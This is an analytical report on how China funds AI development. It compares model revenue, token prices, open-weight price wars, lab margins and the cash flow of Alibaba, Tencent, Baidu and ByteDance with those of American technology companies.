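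Cheng Shi, chief economist at ICBC International, makes the fullest Chinese argument that control of finance is a national advantage. ICBC International is part of China's largest bank, which the state controls. According to China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race*, Cheng thinks each great technology has favoured countries with the right institutions. Steam favoured Britain, with its capital markets and property rights, and electricity favoured the United States, with its research and corporations.

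Cheng argues that private investors alone will put too little money into AI, because it needs heavy investment, takes a long time to pay off and benefits many people who don't pay for it. In Cheng's view, the Chinese state can add "patient capital", or money that can wait years for a return, through policy banks (which lend in support of government aims), industry funds, guidance funds and the stock markets.

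Regulators have started to use some of these powers. They use informal instructions, known as window guidance, to press commercial banks to lend to technology companies. They also ask state investors to buy shares to steady prices. If this works, it would protect the labs' ability to sell new shares, one of the weak points in Wright's account.

Cheng adds that cheap power lets the same money buy more computing. Electricity is usually a data centre's largest running cost, and China installed 61% of the world's new solar capacity and 69% of its new wind capacity in 2024.

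Beijing previously used state capital to build up its solar panel and electric vehicle industries, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. ChinaTalk also warns that concentrated funding has been reaching AI ventures faster than the industry can absorb it. That would be wasteful, but it isn't a shortage of money.

Cytera (2026) argues in *The AI Financial Fault Line* that China's state-backed approach may withstand a downturn better than America's. Much of the American boom now depends on bond investors and private lenders, who can stop lending when they lose confidence. A government with a strategic aim has reasons to keep spending even if the expected profits disappear.

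### China need not match American spending

Lee reports in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* that private AI investment in 2025 was 23 times as large in the United States as in China, but that the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 by the AI Index's measure. If so much less money can produce a model nearly as good, a country can fall far behind in spending and still do well in AI.

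In *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (2026), an extract from their book on Chinese business, Joe Ngai and Nick Leung argue that Chinese companies are "industrializing the use of AI" instead of competing to build the most capable model. They begin with China's low costs. An AI engineer there earns about 402,000 yuan ($57,000) a year, far less than in America, and local governments offer data centres subsidies, discounted land and cheap electricity. Shortages of money and chips have also forced Chinese companies to economise, which they say has turned many into "skinny athletes".

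Brookings cites Alibaba, whose developers store the numbers inside their Qwen models less precisely, which can halve the memory the models need without making them worse. It also cites DeepSeek's V3.2 model, which nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, although DeepSeek probably had far less computing power. But some of the savings may come from training on the output of stronger, more expensive American models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale.

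The next step is that cheap and free models spread quickly. Ngai and Leung estimate that Chinese open-weight models account for a third of language model use worldwide, up from almost nothing in late 2024. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, which the company's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called "fast and cheap".

Wide use of AI may then become an advantage in itself. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, believes that Beijing doesn't expect the country with the most powerful model to be the dominant AI power. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a US government commission on China, describes one way wide use could become an advantage. Factories, robots and research laboratories that use AI produce specialised data, which developers can use to improve their models. Over time this could give China an advantage that American companies can't easily copy,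 even if their models stay ahead on standard tests.

Diana Choyleva, of the research firm Enodo Economics, thinks China can pursue frontier models and put AI to wide use at the same time, and that the wide use may matter more for the rest of Asia (*China is betting on spreading AI*, 2026). Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reported that Chinese analysts expect export controls to make frontier training harder, but see room for affordable services to keep growing, increasingly on Chinese chips.

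Ngai and Leung admit that wide use doesn't guarantee revenue. Chinese companies are reluctant to pay for software, and the investor Jun Xu told Ngai and Leung that China's problem is demand, which is "cheaper and smaller" than in America. They expect many Chinese AI companies to look for paying customers abroad.

### What became of the case against a Chinese bubble

Low spending can also look like a financial strength. In December 2025, Xiong Wei, who analyses Chinese internet companies at UBS Securities, argued that it made an AI bubble in China unlikely (Liu 2025, *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*). Xiong said leading Chinese internet companies would spend about 400 billion yuan on capex that year, a tenth as much as their American peers, but had models that performed about as well. Xiong added that the big Chinese cloud companies were using 50% of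 their operating cash flow for capex, compared with 71% for American ones.

Xiong also found no "circular financing", in which a company's investment in a customer comes back to it as sales. In America, Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use the money to buy Nvidia's chips. Xiong said the leading Chinese model developers instead drew on their parent companies' cash.

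Reuters' *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*, a commentary from the same period of restraint, agreed that low spending made a crash less likely. But it argued that price wars and slow adoption keep returns low, which keeps budgets small and puts China at risk of falling behind at the frontier.

A year later, most of that restraint is gone. The table compares capex with revenue, using Xiong's figures for 2025 and the results Ganglani reported for 2026.

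| Companies | Third quarter of | Capex as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Big Chinese cloud companies | 2025 | 10% |
| Their American peers | 2025 | 27% |
| Alibaba | 2026 | 19% |
| Tencent | 2026 | 39% |
| Alibaba and Tencent combined | 2026 | 28% |

Alibaba and Tencent together now spend about the same share of revenue as the American companies did a year earlier. In the first half of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had capex of 208 billion yuan and free cash flow of minus 16 billion, so their operating cash flow was about 192 billion. Capex was roughly 108% of operating cash flow, more than twice the share that Xiong reported. Moody's now describes Chinese cloud companies as more reliant on debt than their American rivals, according to Caixin Global.

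Outside investors also matter more. DeepSeek's $20 billion includes a $15 billion round backed by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, and Alibaba's stake in Moonshot looks like a smaller version of the circular financing that Xiong didn't find in China. Chinese AI companies raised more in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Yicai Global, *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025*). Investors at a business forum played down the danger of a bubble, but Rhodium put DeepSeek's valuation at about 163 times its ARR, according to Huxiu's summary.

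Xiong's argument relied on these companies restraining their spending, and they no longer do. That doesn't prove China has an AI bubble, because heavy spending becomes a bubble only if the returns don't come. The increase also casts some doubt on the view that efficiency can replace spending, since platform companies would have had less reason to double their budgets if efficiency were enough. But they may simply need more servers to run cheap models for more people.

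### The questions on which the views part

Wright and Lau could each be right about different companies. Tencent had money for chips but couldn't get them, whereas Liang says DeepSeek can't afford the training runs it wants. The disagreement depends on five questions, whose answers may differ between the platform companies and the labs.

| Question | What depends on the answer |
| --- | --- |
| Can AI revenue grow fast enough? | If cheap models find enough paying customers, at home or abroad, the funding gap will shrink. If people use the models without paying much, wide adoption will do little to finance the next ones. |
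| Will the platform companies' own cash last? | If it does, they can pay for whatever chips they manage to get. If it runs out, they will compete with the labs for outside money. |
| Can companies keep selling shares? | The labs need this most. A long slump would make Wright's forecast come true for them first. |
| Can debt or the state take the place of share sales? | Cheng expects state-directed finance to fill the gap. Rhodium's analysts expect banks to favour state-owned companies and the government to favour chips. |
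| How much computing power does the money buy? | If only weak or overpriced chips are on sale, extra money will achieve little. If developers keep finding ways to use fewer chips, a smaller budget may be enough. |

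## Why Chinese AI earns so little, and whether it can earn more

Chinese AI models earn little because most of their use is cheap or free. People and companies in China already use them on an enormous scale, so higher prices could in principle close much of the revenue gap with the United States. But higher prices would also reduce use, and some of the extra money would go to companies that had no part in training the models.

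### Who earns the $10.7 billion

Rhodium Group's total covers seven developers. The press has reported Rhodium's estimates for six of them, which leaves about $0.4 billion for the seventh, the video company Kuaishou.

| Developer | ARR | How firm the estimate is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | about $4 billion | Weak. The company publishes no accounts, and the figure includes cloud computing. |
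| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | Fair. The company is listed, but this figure includes cloud computing too. |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | $1.6 billion | Good on the rough size, less so on the exact number. |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | Weak. The company is private. |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | Good. The chief executive gave the figure to investors. |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | Weak. The company is private. |
| Kuaishou | about $0.4 billion | Weak. This is only the remainder. |

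Zhipu told investors that its ARR was $1.8 billion, China Money Network reported. If that figure is more accurate and the total is right, Kuaishou's share falls to $0.2 billion. MiniMax's figure is for August, and about 80% of it came from businesses, up from 30% a year earlier, according to Yicai. Nobody can check the August figure against MiniMax's accounts until the company reports its second-half results.

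Of the estimates large enough to change the total much, ByteDance's is the least reliable. Halving it would cut the total by 19%, while halving both Moonshot's and DeepSeek's would cut it by only 7%. EconoTimes notes that the ByteDance and Alibaba figures also cover related businesses, so some of their combined $6.4 billion may come from renting out servers that run other companies' software.

Very little of ByteDance's $4 billion comes from Doubao, its popular chatbot. The app brings in less than 1 million yuan a day, according to Huxiu's summary of the Rhodium report. That is at most $54 million a year, or just over 1% of the total. The rest presumably comes from businesses that use ByteDance's models through its cloud and from subscribers to its video generator, Seedance.

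### What 140 trillion tokens a day could earn

AI companies measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text (often parts of words) that a model reads and writes. China processed 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024, according to official figures reported by Gordon.

Companies usually quote prices per million tokens. At 140 trillion tokens a day, China would use about 51 billion batches of a million tokens a year, so each dollar in the average price would bring in about $51 billion a year. The table shows annual revenue from the same usage at different prices.

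| Average price per million tokens | What the price represents | Yearly revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.06 | ByteDance's ARR divided by Doubao's token use in June | $3 billion |
| $0.21 | All seven developers' ARR divided by national use in March | $10.7 billion |
| $0.24 | List price of Z.ai's cheap model GLM-5.3 Flash | $12 billion |
| $2.05 | Price needed to match OpenAI and Anthropic | $105 billion |
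| $2.15 | List price of Z.ai's newest model, GLM 5.4 | $110 billion |

The two list prices are averages that assume a model reads three tokens for every one it writes, because companies charge less for tokens read than for tokens written. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the same ratio to compare prices in *GLM-5.3-Flash*. At GLM 5.4's price, China's token use in March would have brought in slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, so a shortage of users can't explain the revenue gap.

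These calculations don't predict revenue at higher prices, because much of the use would vanish at $2 per million tokens, especially among people who now pay nothing. The revenue figure also includes sales abroad, which a count of tokens processed in China may miss.

Even so, 21 cents is probably higher than the current average price. Doubao's models alone handled more than 180 trillion tokens a day in June, Huxiu reported, more than the whole country used per day in March. Dividing all seven developers' revenue by Doubao's tokens alone gives only 16 cents.

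The price gap is similar when measured by the cost of a whole task, which accounts for some models needing more tokens than others to do the same work. According to Artificial Analysis estimates reported by Huxiu, most leading Chinese models cost 4 to 50 cents per standard task, even after this year's price rises. The most expensive GPT models cost $1 to $2, and the best Claude models cost $2 to $4.

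Low prices attract users. By July, Chinese models were handling more than four times as many tokens as American ones on OpenRouter. *China's cheap AI flood* (Yuqi Cheng, 2026) attributes this lead to price rather than capability. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the lead, because the platform makes switching models easy and so attracts developers who shop around.

### Free chatbots

Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but earns less than 1 million yuan a day, or under 2 yuan ($0.27) per daily user per year. Most of this income is commission on shopping. A company that started charging for its chatbot would risk losing users to free rivals, and large platform companies can afford to keep their chatbots free for a long time.

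In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba reported its AI apps as a separate business for the first time. They brought in 3 billion yuan and made an adjusted operating loss of 14 billion yuan, according to Huxiu.

A free product can earn a lot from advertising. Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok, has 750 to 800 million daily users and takes in an estimated 1 billion yuan or more a day from advertisers, about 1.3 yuan per user. If Doubao earned that much from each of its 200 million daily users, it would bring in about $14 billion a year, more than all seven developers earn now.

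That is surely too optimistic for the near future. People scrolling through videos see a lot of advertisements, whereas a chatbot that slipped them into its answers could lose users' trust. Some advertisers would also just move money from Douyin to Doubao. But it shows that consumer AI can become a large business even if Chinese consumers don't start paying for subscriptions. Morgan Stanley expects consumer AI to generate up to 294 billion yuan ($44 billion) in 2030, 凤凰网 reported.

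### Businesses that seldom pay for software

Chinese companies have long been reluctant to pay for software, and AI developers now face the same reluctance. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* describes a 2025 ranking of the world's 100 highest-earning AI apps from private companies. Only four came from Chinese developers, and they earned about 1.2% of the total. Of the 23 highest-earning Chinese apps, 19 made most of their money abroad.

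The ranking leaves out listed companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and it predates this year's growth. Rui Ma, whose consultancy helped compile the ranking, said Chinese start-ups tend to pursue quick income from sources such as public-sector projects. Ma also said seeking customers worldwide takes more capital, which is harder to raise in China.

Some Chinese customers do pay well. State-owned companies, banks and government agencies often can't send their data to a cloud service, so Zhipu installs its models on their own machines. This business had a gross margin of 59.1% in the first half of 2025, according to China Innovation Watch. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, before deducting research and other overheads. Zhipu's cloud sales had a gross margin of minus 0.4% in the same period.

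Installed systems are harder to replace than a cloud service, which may be one reason they earn more. A developer who uses a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, can often switch to a cheaper model by changing a few lines of code.

### A price war among the sellers

That tempts sellers to cut prices, even below cost. SiliconFlow, the largest Chinese token seller that doesn't belong to a cloud giant, had a gross margin of minus 119% on its main product when it applied to go public, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Toll Booth*. It spent 2.19 yuan providing the service for every yuan it took in.

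Companies taking such losses are betting that the cost of running models will fall faster than prices, and that whoever has the most customers by then will win the market. Costs are falling quickly, but if every company passes its savings on to customers, they may never make a profit.

MiniMax wants its M3.1 model to cost about a third as much to run as its M3 model did at launch, and plans to use the savings to lower prices, according to Yicai. If its price also fell to a third, MiniMax would have to sell three times as many tokens to make the same gross profit. That is quite possible, since its token use in July was 20 times its January level, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026).

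The larger companies are under pressure too. Alibaba's cloud business had an adjusted operating margin of 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 39% for Amazon's and 34% for Google's. Alibaba's Eddie Wu thinks it can reach 20%, which would still be far below both.

### GLM-5.3 Flash and the cost of giving a model away

Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, so other companies can sell the same models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash on 26 August under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run it commercially for free. Z.ai said the model outperformed GLM-5.2 at about a tenth of the price, according to a post on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026). GLM-5.3 Flash uses only 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters for each token, which makes it cheap for both Z.ai and its competitors to run.

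Stan reported that Z.ai halved its prices for two weeks to persuade users to run its model on Z.ai's servers. But by November, about 20 other companies were charging less than Z.ai for the same model.

On 12 October, the price comparison *GLM 5.3 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 35 competing providers. The table shows what a job in which the model reads 3 million tokens and writes 1 million would cost at five of their prices.

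| Seller | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the job | What Z.ai probably receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai | $0.15 | $0.50 | $0.95 | $0.95 |
| StreamLake | $0.06 | $0.20 | $0.38 | nothing |
| DeepInfra | $0.075 | $0.25 | $0.48 | nothing |
| CoreWeave | $0.15 | $0.50 | $0.95 | nothing |
| Morph | $0.06 | $1.00 | $1.18 | nothing |

The last column is based on Rhodium's finding, reported by Huxiu, that cloud companies usually pay no licence fee for Chinese open-weight models. Z.ai therefore loses a sale whenever a customer buys access to its model from CoreWeave or StreamLake, even though CoreWeave charges the same price as Z.ai.

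Some offers that look cheaper than Z.ai's are not. Nineteen listings have lower prices than Z.ai for the tokens the model reads, but six of those, including Morph's, have higher prices for the tokens it writes. Some sellers, including DeepInfra, also store the model's numbers less precisely than Z.ai does, which cuts costs but may make the answers slightly worse. StreamLake, however, uses the same precision as Z.ai and charges 60% less.

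Other companies can charge less than Z.ai partly because they didn't pay for the research. Suppose the job in the table costs any seller 30 cents to run. At a price of 38 cents, any seller would make 8 cents in gross profit, but Z.ai would have to spend its 8 cents on training GLM-5.3 Flash and its successor.

How much revenue Z.ai loses this way is unclear. Outside companies handled 75% of GLM-5 use on OpenRouter, which isn't unusual, since they also handled about 70% of the tokens for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The 75% share doesn't mean Z.ai would earn four times as much if it kept its models closed, because OpenRouter is only one sales channel and many of its users would have picked another cheap model instead. Releasing the weights for free is also good advertising. Z.ai's ARR rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, while other companies were selling its models.

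Labs can also delay the competition by keeping new models closed at first, as Gordon reported Alibaba and Z.ai have done with some recent ones. Z.ai released GLM 5.4 with open weights from the start, on 2 December, and a day later seven companies were selling it, according to *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Only one charged less than Z.ai, by 14% for input and 9% for output, but bigger discounts may take longer to appear.

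### Why falling margins and DeepSeek's 83% can both be true

Zhipu's gross margin fell from 41% in 2025 to 26% in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's fell from 25% to 18%, according to Huxiu. Both companies seem to earn less from each sale as they grow.

Zhipu's overall margin probably fell mainly because of a change in what it sells. In the first half of 2025, cloud sales with almost no margin made up 15% of its revenue. A year later, customers who pay by use brought in about 90%. If the other 10% still had a margin of 59%, pay-by-use sales must have had a margin of about 22% to give an overall margin of 26%. The fastest-growing part of Zhipu's business was therefore probably becoming more profitable even as the overall margin fell.

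Whether MiniMax's margin fell depends on the period chosen. According to Bu, it rose from 12.1% in the first half of 2025 to 17.9% in the first half of 2026. But the 25% margin for 2025 as a whole implies roughly 33% in the second half of that year, followed by a sharp drop. With swings this large, two half-year figures don't show much of a trend.

DeepSeek's API reportedly had a gross margin of 83% in July, about the same as Anthropic's, even though its prices are much lower. Its running costs must therefore be lower too, and a low-priced model can evidently make money on each request.

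DeepSeek's company-wide margin was only about 45% that month, compared with about 65% at Anthropic. If nearly all of DeepSeek's revenue comes from the API, serving API customers costs 17 of every 100 yuan it earns. Another 38 yuan must go on other services, most likely the free chatbot.

Neither figure includes the cost of developing the next model. At a 45% margin, DeepSeek's $500 million of ARR leaves about $225 million a year for research, staff and everything else. The company has raised more than $20 billion from investors, nearly 90 times as much.

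### Where more revenue could come from

Most Chinese labs and cloud companies have raised prices in 2026. Zhipu increased its subscription price by 30% in February, and ByteDance raised Seedance's prices three times in April, The Wire China reported. The last increase took an annual subscription from 2,599 to 3,099 yuan. In August, DeepSeek raised its prices and began charging more at busy times.

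These price increases partly reflect a shortage of computing power. Zhipu said it needed to invest more just to maintain its service, so some of the extra revenue will go to chips and servers. Meanwhile, developers keep releasing cheaper models such as GLM-5.3 Flash. If all seven developers raised their prices by 30% and lost no customers, their combined ARR would reach only about $14 billion.

American companies are also cutting prices. OpenAI cut the API price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% on 30 July, and a week later made the model the default in the free version of ChatGPT. A Chinese lab that raises its prices too far now risks losing customers to American companies as well as Chinese ones.

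Around May, ByteDance tested subscriptions to Doubao at 68, 200 and 500 yuan, presumably per month. Many users reacted angrily, fearing that ByteDance would make the free version worse. Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. If 1% of them bought the cheapest subscription, ByteDance would earn about $420 million a year, and if 5% did, about $2.1 billion. That would be useful income, but about a quarter of Doubao's users would have to subscribe before it doubled the revenue of the seven developers.

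Some Chinese AI companies earn most of their revenue abroad, where customers are more used to paying for software. MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026. Moonshot has earned more than half of its revenue abroad since late 2025, and Kuaishou's video generator, Kling, got 75% of its ARR from foreign customers as of March. But the home market may be improving, because MiniMax's mainland revenue rose more than fivefold in a year while its foreign revenue roughly tripled.

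Chinese models could win large American customers too. About 80% of business revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the top 1% of their customers, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited by Huxiu. These customers have good reason to look for savings, and companies including AT&T and Deloitte are using more low-cost open models. But if they run a Chinese model through an American cloud company, the lab that made it may get nothing.

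Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from selling its Kimi K3 model. It has some bargaining power because K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large for most businesses to run themselves. The talks were still early in late August, and the companies had yet to agree on how to audit token use or who could see the data.

Even if Moonshot received 30% of sales, the cloud companies would have to sell about $3.3 billion of K3 services a year to double its current ARR of $1 billion. A deal with a Chinese cloud company would help the lab but add nothing to the sector's income, because the money would move from one Chinese company to another. Foreign deals would bring in new money, but Rhodium warns that they would also leave the labs more exposed to political disputes.

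**Advertising.** Tencent credits AI with growth in its advertising business, and that growth doesn't depend on anyone buying an AI subscription. Independent labs get none of this income unless Tencent buys their services or shares. For platform companies, advertising income from AI may matter more than model sales. Robin Li, who runs Baidu, said in May that apps and AI agents would lead the next phase and that model subscriptions were becoming less important.

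### How many doublings the 2027 plans require

Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend $193 billion on AI infrastructure in 2027. Chinese model revenue would have to reach about $25 billion, 2.4 times the current figure, to match this year's American ratio of revenue to spending of 13%. The table compares this target with easier and harder ones.

| Target for 2027 | ARR needed | Doublings from $10.7 billion | Time per doubling, August 2026 to December 2027 |
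| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep this year's Chinese ratio of 7.7% | $15 billion | 0.5 | 34 months |
| Reach this year's American ratio of 13% | $25 billion | 1.2 | 13 months |
| Equal one year's depreciation | $54 billion | 2.3 | 7 months |
| Equal all of 2027's capex | $193 billion | 4.2 | 4 months |

The depreciation target uses the hypothetical data centre's rate of 12% a year and counts everything built from 2024 to 2027.

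The American ratio looks achievable. Zhipu's ARR doubled more than four times in seven months, and MiniMax's roughly quadrupled between February and August. But these companies started from very little, and ByteDance and Alibaba earn 60% of the total. If those two didn't grow at all, the other five would have to more than quadruple their combined ARR, from $4.3 billion to about $19 billion.

The American ratio is also rising. Anthropic's ARR may pass $100 billion by the end of 2026, according to a New York Times report cited by Huxiu. If OpenAI's stayed at $40 billion, their combined ARR would equal 17.5% of this year's American spending. To match that ratio, Chinese developers would need to earn about $34 billion in 2027, which would take 1.7 doublings of their revenue.

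Catching up with the American ratio would not close China's funding gap. Revenue of $25 billion and capex of $193 billion would leave a gap of $168 billion, up from $128 billion in 2026. Faster growth might widen it for a while, because more customers need more servers and successful labs have more reason to start training the next model.

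## Whether the big technology companies can pay from their own cash

Model revenue will fall far short of China's AI spending in 2027, so the platform companies must fund most of it from their older businesses, mainly shopping, games and advertising. According to Rhodium Group, the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026, while their capex reached 208 billion.

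### From a surplus to a large deficit

Comparing a full year with half a year makes the fall look bigger than it was. At the 2025 rate, the three companies would have had a surplus of 85 billion yuan over six months, so they were about 100 billion yuan worse off. The 2025 surplus was also larger because Tencent couldn't get all the chips it wanted.

Cash flow is also uneven over the year. Alibaba (2026) reported a free cash outflow of 46.6 billion yuan for the financial year that ended in March. About 41 billion of that came in the first half and only 6 billion in the second, so a single bad half-year might mean little.

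The third quarter of 2026 was much worse, though. The table shows it in billions of yuan.

| Company | Cash from operations | Capex paid | Free cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent | 2.6 | 65.1 | −69.1 |
| Alibaba | 15.7 | 50.5 | −34.5 |
| Baidu | 2.8 | 7.3 | −4.7 |
| All three | 21.1 | 122.9 | −108.3 |

The Tencent figures come from 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026), and the Alibaba figures come from Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Alibaba* (2026). To calculate free cash flow, Tencent also subtracts payments for media content and leases, which were 6.6 billion yuan in this quarter. The other rows don't add up exactly because of rounding and small differences in definition.

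The companies' combined free cash flow for the first nine months of 2026 was about minus 124 billion yuan ($19 billion). The outflow in the third quarter was nearly seven times as large as in the whole first half. To match their 2025 result, they would need to generate 294 billion yuan of free cash flow in the fourth quarter, which is unrealistic.

Most of the change since June happened at Tencent. Its free cash flow fell from 56.7 billion yuan in the first quarter to minus 13.8 billion in the second, according to 万 (2026), in *腾讯Q2营收同比增长11%超预期，算力采购大幅推高资本开支至527.8亿元，自由现金流转负*. Tencent's free cash flow was still positive for the half-year, at about 43 billion, and Alibaba and Baidu must have had a combined free cash flow of about minus 59 billion.

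### What Tencent paid in advance

Tencent's operating cash flow in the third quarter was only 2.6 billion yuan, although its net profit was 65 billion. The difference is largely money that Tencent paid in advance for computing power. These prepayments reduce operating cash flow but not that quarter's profit, and they don't appear in capex.

In the second quarter, Tencent paid out 110 billion yuan for AI and other infrastructure, of which about 51 billion was prepayments and 59 billion was capex. Capex alone therefore leaves out nearly half of the total. The next table shows the calculation for that quarter and the one after it, in billions of yuan.

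| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating cash before AI prepayments, less media content and leases | about 97 | 82.0 |
| Capex paid | about −59 | −65.1 |
| Free cash flow without prepayments | 37.6 | 16.9 |
| AI prepayments | −51.4 | −86.0 |
| Free cash flow | −13.8 | −69.1 |

Without the prepayments, Tencent would have covered all its capex from operations in both quarters, with money left over. The three companies together would have covered about 87% of their third-quarter capex from operations, instead of 17%.

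How worrying this is depends on what Tencent bought. Much of this money probably went on computing that Tencent will rent, because a company would normally record a deposit on servers it will own as an investment. When Tencent uses the rented computing, it will record the cost without paying again, which will make later cash flow look better. Martin Lau told investors in August that the company could resell some of its computing orders for over 30% more than it had paid a few months earlier (界面新闻, 2026). The early purchases therefore look shrewd, but the high resale price depends on computing power staying scarce.

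Reported capex can also exceed the cash paid out. Tencent reported third-quarter capex of 81.4 billion yuan, 16.3 billion more than it paid that quarter, probably because of supplier credit. iTiger's *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves* (2025) says Tencent typically pays for servers after 60 days, so much of the 16.3 billion should fall due in the fourth quarter. The same delay probably explains why Rhodium's second-quarter figure is 59 billion, while Tencent reported 52.8 billion.

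Tencent's James Mitchell told investors in November that prepayments would decline now that the company had secured long-term contracts, and that they might reverse in some quarters. Tencent's capex is to stay near this year's peak through 2027, with a clear financial improvement expected from 2028, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

These plans are barely affordable. If Tencent paid out 81.4 billion yuan for capex every quarter and its businesses kept generating 82 billion in cash, its free cash flow would be about zero. It would have to fund any further prepayments from savings or borrowing.

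### Household spending and the price war

In 2025, 57% of the big cloud companies' revenue depended on consumption in China, through shopping, entertainment and advertising, according to Huxiu's summary of the Rhodium report. If households buy less, merchants earn less and pay less for advertising, and the cloud companies have less to spend on chips. Few could make up the loss abroad, because Chinese cloud companies earn 90 to 95% of their revenue at home, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate reported by Lee.

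Rhodium's main example is Alibaba, whose e-commerce profit fell 44% in the financial year that ended in March. The main cause was a price war with JD.com and Meituan, in which Alibaba spent heavily to win customers for deliveries within the hour, so the fall is weaker evidence of poor household spending than it seems. Alibaba (2026) also named this delivery business, not AI, as the main reason its free cash flow fell in the last quarter of 2025.

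A company can stop a price war, or at least spend less on it. In the third quarter of 2026, Alibaba's e-commerce profit was 243% higher than a year earlier, according to 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026), and its losses on fast delivery were still shrinking. The increase is so large mainly because profit was so low a year earlier, but Alibaba has still recovered much of the cash that the price war was costing it.

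There are also signs of weak demand. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the fees merchants pay for advertising and other services on the company's Chinese shopping sites fell 7% from a year earlier. Alibaba says they would have grown by 1% without a change in how it counts certain incentives, and it blames the slowdown mainly on "weaker transaction activities".

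The three companies had combined revenue of about 510 billion yuan in the third quarter, and 57% of that is about 290 billion. If a spending slump cut that part by 5% and the companies couldn't reduce any costs, they would have roughly 15 billion yuan less each quarter. That is a substantial amount, but Tencent's prepayments alone were nearly six times as large. The 2026 deficits come mostly from higher AI spending, and slow consumption mainly makes them harder to close.

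The effect also differs widely between companies. Tencent's advertising revenue rose 19% in the third quarter and its revenue from games in China rose 11%. Baidu's advertising revenue fell 22%, to 11.9 billion yuan, according to 凤凰网财经's *百度三季度收入持平利润大降* (2026). Tencent sells advertising in the same economy, so weak consumption can't fully explain Baidu's decline.

Baidu has replaced the lost advertising revenue with cloud sales, which grew 94% but are less profitable. Its main business kept 39.4% of its revenue after direct costs, down from 47.3% a year earlier. A platform company whose advertising shrinks while its cloud business grows can therefore report steady revenue and still have less money to invest.

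AI products use up some of the cash that the companies could otherwise spend on capex. Tencent's adjusted operating profit was 68.1 billion yuan in the third quarter, and would have been 83.3 billion without its new AI products. Those products reduced profit by about 15 billion yuan, up from about 10 billion the quarter before.

Alibaba's AI laboratories and apps had an adjusted loss of 10.5 billion yuan, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), but its cloud and chip business made 8.8 billion yuan, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Together, the two businesses lost 1.7 billion yuan after depreciation on the servers, down from 8.2 billion in the previous quarter. Alibaba's AI is close to covering its running costs, but the company still has to pay for next year's servers in advance.

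### ByteDance might need more than Douyin earns

The free cash flow figures exclude ByteDance, whose 2026 capex could be anywhere from the 160 billion yuan in its March budget to a reported $70 billion (about 470 billion yuan). The higher figure would be more than Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together paid in capex in the first nine months of 2026.

ByteDance doesn't publish its profits, so outsiders can only estimate what it can afford. Douyin earns an estimated 1 billion yuan a day from advertisers, or about 365 billion a year. Tencent keeps 52% of its advertising revenue after direct costs. If ByteDance kept the same share, Douyin's advertising would leave about 190 billion yuan a year to pay for staff, marketing, research, tax and capex.

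That would have been roughly enough for the March budget, but it is well under half of what the $70 billion plan would cost. The true surplus could be much larger, because ByteDance has other income, including from TikTok and shopping on Douyin. But according to Huxiu's summary, ByteDance has turned to foreign banks for much of the increase. This is some evidence that it could not easily pay for the increase itself, although companies also borrow for convenience.

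### The same squeeze at five American companies

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have also spent most of their surplus cash. Rhodium puts their combined free cash flow at $191 billion in 2025 and $14 billion in the first half of 2026. The table compares them with the three Chinese companies, with yuan converted at 6.7 to the dollar.

| | Three Chinese companies | Five American companies |
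| --- | --- | --- |
| Free cash flow in 2025 | $25 billion | $191 billion |
| Half of that | $13 billion | $96 billion |
| First half of 2026 | −$2 billion | $14 billion |
| Fall per half-year | $15 billion | $82 billion |
| Capex as a share of operating cash flow | about 108% | nearly 100% |

The American share is a Morgan Stanley estimate that Huxiu quotes. Over the previous ten years, the share averaged only about 40%. So companies in both countries that used to generate far more cash than they could invest now spend about as much as they earn, or more.

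In dollars, the American companies' free cash flow fell more than five times as much as the Chinese companies'. The American companies could absorb the drop because they started with a much larger surplus, and their free cash flow was still slightly above zero in June. Rhodium's American figures end in June, so comparing them with the Chinese companies' very poor third quarter would be unfair.

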